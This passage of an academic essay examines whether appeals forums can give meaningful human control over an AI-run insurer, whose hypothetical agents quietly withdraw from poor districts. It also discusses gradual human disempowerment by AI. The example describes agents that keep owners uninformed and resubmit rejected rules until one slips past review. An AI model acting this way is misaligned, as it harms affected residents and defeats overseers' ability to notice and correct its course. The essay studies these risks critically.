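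The change escapes challenge in four ways.

**No one receives a decision.** A family that moves into one of the districts sees no advertisement for the policy and finds no broker who sells it. The agents haven't refused the family anything, so they send no notice and the family has nothing to appeal.

**The harm is spread across many people.** The agents add 1.5% a year to premiums in the poor districts and leave the others unchanged. On a premium of €800, that is €12 in the first year, too little to justify an afternoon of paperwork, but it adds up to €600,000 across all 50,000 customers. The worse effects fall on the districts as a whole. Banks often require insurance for a mortgage, so buyers become scarcer and house prices fall, but no homeowner can prove how much of her loss the insurer caused.

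In each act, the agents accurately apply the rule, which is to spend money where it earns most and to price according to cost. The withdrawal also makes the next step correct under that rule, because it leaves fewer customers to share fixed costs. If the claims office for these districts costs €500,000 a year, the cost per customer rises from €10 to €23 over ten years. A reviewer who checked the higher premium would find that the costs justified it.

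**The forum has no power over the rule.** Suppose a resident collects ten years of figures and shows the reviewer what has happened. The reviewer is convinced and alarmed. But she has authority only over individual premiums and claims, and the resident's premium is correct under the rule.

Any one of these would be enough to protect the policy from challenge. Giving the reviewer power over the formula would not help if no case about the formula reached her. A good appeals system may even make matters worse, because each refusal costs the insurer money for notices, reviews and reversals, while not advertising costs nothing. Agents instructed to save money would learn to shrink the business without refusing people. In the earlier calculation, the chance that the forum strikes out the withdrawal is zero, so the forum does not deter it.

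The withdrawal might be defensible. Claims in the poor districts may be unusually high, in which case customers elsewhere pay to keep the insurer there. A real insurer would also face regulators, many of whom review premiums. And insurers run by humans have abandoned poor neighborhoods too, so the example doesn't show that AI agents would treat people worse. But at a human-run insurer, somebody would probably have proposed leaving, or noticed it happening and asked whether it should, while in the example no human considers the question.

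### Gradual loss of influence in a whole society

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process on a much larger scale in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that incremental AI development could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state to the point of existential catastrophe, even without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile system. The reason is that these societal systems have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, all of whom can withhold their cooperation. As AI takes over the work, people lose this leverage even if they keep all their legal rights.

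A human-run insurer has local brokers, claims assessors and managers, some of whom live in the districts it is leaving. They hear complaints that nobody would file as an appeal, and they can object, delay or resign. This brings human reasons into the organization at many points, though it isn't formal contestation. An AI-run insurer loses all of this, so a formal channel designed to catch errors has to do what staff used to do informally.

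If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the formal channel could also weaken. If one insurer's forum made it stay in unprofitable districts, customers elsewhere might switch to a cheaper insurer that had left those districts. A legislature could solve this by imposing the same duty on all insurers, unless it had come to depend on AI-run companies for tax revenue and advice.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this type for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans are gradually disempowered. Progress might well stall, or people might react long before they lost control of the state. The insurer example avoids this criticism because it needs only software that moves an advertising budget to wherever the return is highest. But it supports a much weaker conclusion, since people can pass a law that brings the insurer back as long as they control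 the state.

*Gradual Disempowerment* recommends both slowing the growth of AI's influence and finding ways to strengthen people's influence. Contestation could help with the second, though the flawless appeals system would help very little.

### Whose reasons count, and who answers

The two conditions of meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, give different results for the insurer. Whether its behavior tracks human reasons depends on whose reasons count.

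| Whose reasons | What the insurer responds to | What flawless appeals add |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and applicants | The facts of each application or claim | Correction of every error |
| Other residents of the poor districts | Nothing | Nothing, since they have no case to bring |
| Owners | Their written instruction to earn a steady profit | Little, apart from exposing costly mistakes |
| The public | Whatever the law requires | Nothing, unless the forum may consider the public interest |

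If only the owners' reasons count, the insurer does well and contestation is hardly necessary. Even then, the agents are responding to a sentence the owners wrote ten years ago. An owner who grew up in one of the districts might be appalled to learn what her instruction has led to, and the agents have no reason to tell her.

If only the owners' reasons counted, human control would also be compatible with domination, because one group of humans would direct an organization that others were subject to. The reasons of affected people therefore have to count as well. They can't all prevail, since residents want the insurer to stay and customers elsewhere want lower premiums. Tracking can require at most that strong reasons on either side be able to change the result. In the example, the residents' reasons can change a premium that the agents miscalculated, but they can't affect the insurer's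 withdrawal.

It is also hard to trace the withdrawal to a human who understood it and answers for it. The appeals reviewer answers for her rulings, but she had no authority over the withdrawal and can't fairly be blamed for it. The owners could have stopped it but may not have known about it. They might cite the appeals system as proof that they run a responsible company, much as Green says agencies use human oversight to avoid blame.

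Pettit's account of virtual control suggests how a forum could make someone answerable for the organization's course. Editors who can stop any article share responsibility with the author for everything they print. A reviewer with authority over every rule would likewise share responsibility for the rules she left alone. But Pettit also says that the people are partly responsible for the shape of decisions they don't contest, which would be unfair to residents who never learned that the insurer was leaving. In another of his examples, which *Non-domination and Political Institutions* retells, a rider controls a horse with loose reins as long as she is ready to pull them if it turns the wrong way. She would lose that control if she fell asleep, even if the horse kept heading home.

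An organization can satisfy either condition without the other. If the insurer's agents automatically softened any rule that drew many complaints, they would track some of the affected people's reasons, but no human would be answerable. Robodebt had the opposite problem. Identifiable ministers and officials were in charge of it, but hundreds of tribunal rulings did not lead them to change their method. A forum helps with tracing when it can summon a particular person and make her explain the organization's direction, but it helps with tracking only if what she hears there can change that direction.

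### What would let a challenge reach the course

The insurer would need four additions, roughly one for each way in which its withdrawal escaped challenge.

Contestation would need purposes specific enough for people to show that the organization has departed from them. If an insurer is told to earn a profit, nobody can show that it disobeyed by leaving poor districts. If its owners had promised to insure homes throughout the region at premiums that reflect risk, a resident could argue that leaving broke the promise. The insurer would also have to publish the number of homes it covers in each district and treat a large decline as a decision that people can contest. Because the number falls by 8% a year, the withdrawal would exceed a limit of 10% below a fixed starting point in the second year, but it would never exceed a limit of 10% in any single year. The drawbacks are that competitors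 learn about the insurer's plans and owners lose some freedom to adapt. For example, they might regret a promise to cover every district after a series of floods.

Groups, including groups of non-customers, would need standing so that residents could pool their small, indirect harms. That would also let competitors and wealthy customers tie the insurer up in disputes, as Shapiro fears. As a partial remedy, he would give the right to insist on deliberation only to people whose basic interests are at stake, meaning the security, nutrition, health and education a person needs to live as a normal adult. A homeowner who can't sell or repair her house arguably qualifies, but an investor who wants a higher dividend doesn't. Someone would have to judge the cases in between, and residents would need money for lawyers and statisticians.

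The forum would need the power to suspend a rule while it considers the challenge, because otherwise the agents could finish withdrawing from the districts before it decided. If the rule turns out to be sound, the suspension will have cost the insurer money. For example, if staying in the districts costs €200,000 a month, a 90-day suspension costs about €600,000, or about 63 cents for each of the other 950,000 customers. But a suspension lasting years, or dozens of suspensions at once, could threaten the insurer's ability to pay claims. The forum therefore needs a time limit and a fallback, such as the last version of the rule that a human approved.

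Finally, when the forum strikes down a rule, a body made up of people would have to write the replacement, after hearing from the agents and the people affected. Otherwise, the agents will write another rule with the same aim. Suppose they submit a new version every month and face no penalty for rejection, and the forum has an independent 80% chance of catching the fault each time. The chance that it catches all 12 versions in a year is 0.8¹², or about 7%, so there is about a 93% chance that at least one harmful version gets through. This can happen even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone, as long as they keep looking for a version that passes.

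McCormick has proposed something similar for the United States, as a thought experiment. *Non-domination and Political Institutions* describes a panel of 51 citizens, chosen by lot for one year from everyone outside the richest 10% of households. During that year, the panel could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision, and call one referendum. The insurer could have a much smaller panel. Paying 15 residents and customers €200 each per day for 20 days a year would cost €60,000, plus fees for expert advisers whom the agents did not choose.

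Pettit opposes giving full legislative power to a body chosen by lot, because it could choose its own questions and answer them without facing voters. The insurer could reduce this danger by letting the forum decide which rules need rewriting and the panel decide only what replaces them. The panel might still write a bad rule, such as one that sets premiums too low to cover claims, because its members would know less about insurance than the agents. The insurer would also be less AI-run, since people would write its most disputed rules.

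### Combining individual rights with regulation and participation

Regulators could do some of this work for all insurers at once. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) argues that no single approach can address people's three concerns about automated decisions. People want to be treated with dignity, to be given legitimate reasons for decisions, and to be protected from harms such as error and bias. She therefore argues for combining individual rights, which can address dignity and justification, with regulation of whole systems, which is better suited to preventing widespread harm. She wants public authorities and companies to develop this regulation together.

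The insurer example supports Kaminski's argument. The insurer treats each customer who appeals with respect, but the appeals don't reveal the withdrawal. A regulator with figures for every district would notice the withdrawal in a year or two but would not know that the agents had misread one family's claim. Kaminski also warns that the two approaches will sometimes conflict. For example, the insurer might make exceptions for everyone who complains, which would improve the regulator's figures without changing the rule.

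Kaminski's proposal needs some adapting, because collaboration assumes that a company has people for the regulator to work with. At the insurer, the regulator's staff would negotiate with agents that could produce a hundred pages of plausible standards overnight. The staff might end up correcting the agents' drafts, in which case the agents would be writing the regulation as well as the insurer's rules. Kaminski holds that collaborative regulation will fail without some accountability to the public and to the people affected. That accountability is even more important here, and it costs money, because the regulator needs enough independent experts to write its own first draft.

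Some philosophers think the people affected should also help write the rules. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, distinguish two reasons for this. The first is that participation may lead to better systems, in which case an organization with excellent results could do without it. They cite Holm, who argues that accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of an algorithm used in referral decisions. Wielinga and Buijsman prefer the second, relational reason, which is that listening to people is part of treating them as equals and avoiding domination. They draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that justice requires that people can help determine the conditions under which they act. On this view, the residents of the poor districts should have a say in where the insurer does business, even if its agents would have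 reached the same conclusion without them.

Wielinga and Buijsman also cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer to them, but letting them try out other divisions, discuss them and depart from its recommendation did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. This might mean that people value having a say for its own sake. As Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, it might also mean that the participants tried the alternatives and saw that the algorithm's division was the best available. Either way, the groups could choose a different result, which the insurer's residents cannot do.

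The argument from equality is a good reason to let people help write the rules as well as edit them. But participation takes time, and Wielinga and Buijsman discuss the worry that it can be exploitative, since a company may expect the people it has harmed to explain their problems without pay. It can also produce the wrong result. If all the insurer's customers voted on whether it should stay in the poor districts, those who lived elsewhere would outnumber the residents by 19 to 1 and could vote to leave in order to lower their premiums. The residents would have had an equal part in writing the rule but would still need a forum with the power to strike it out.
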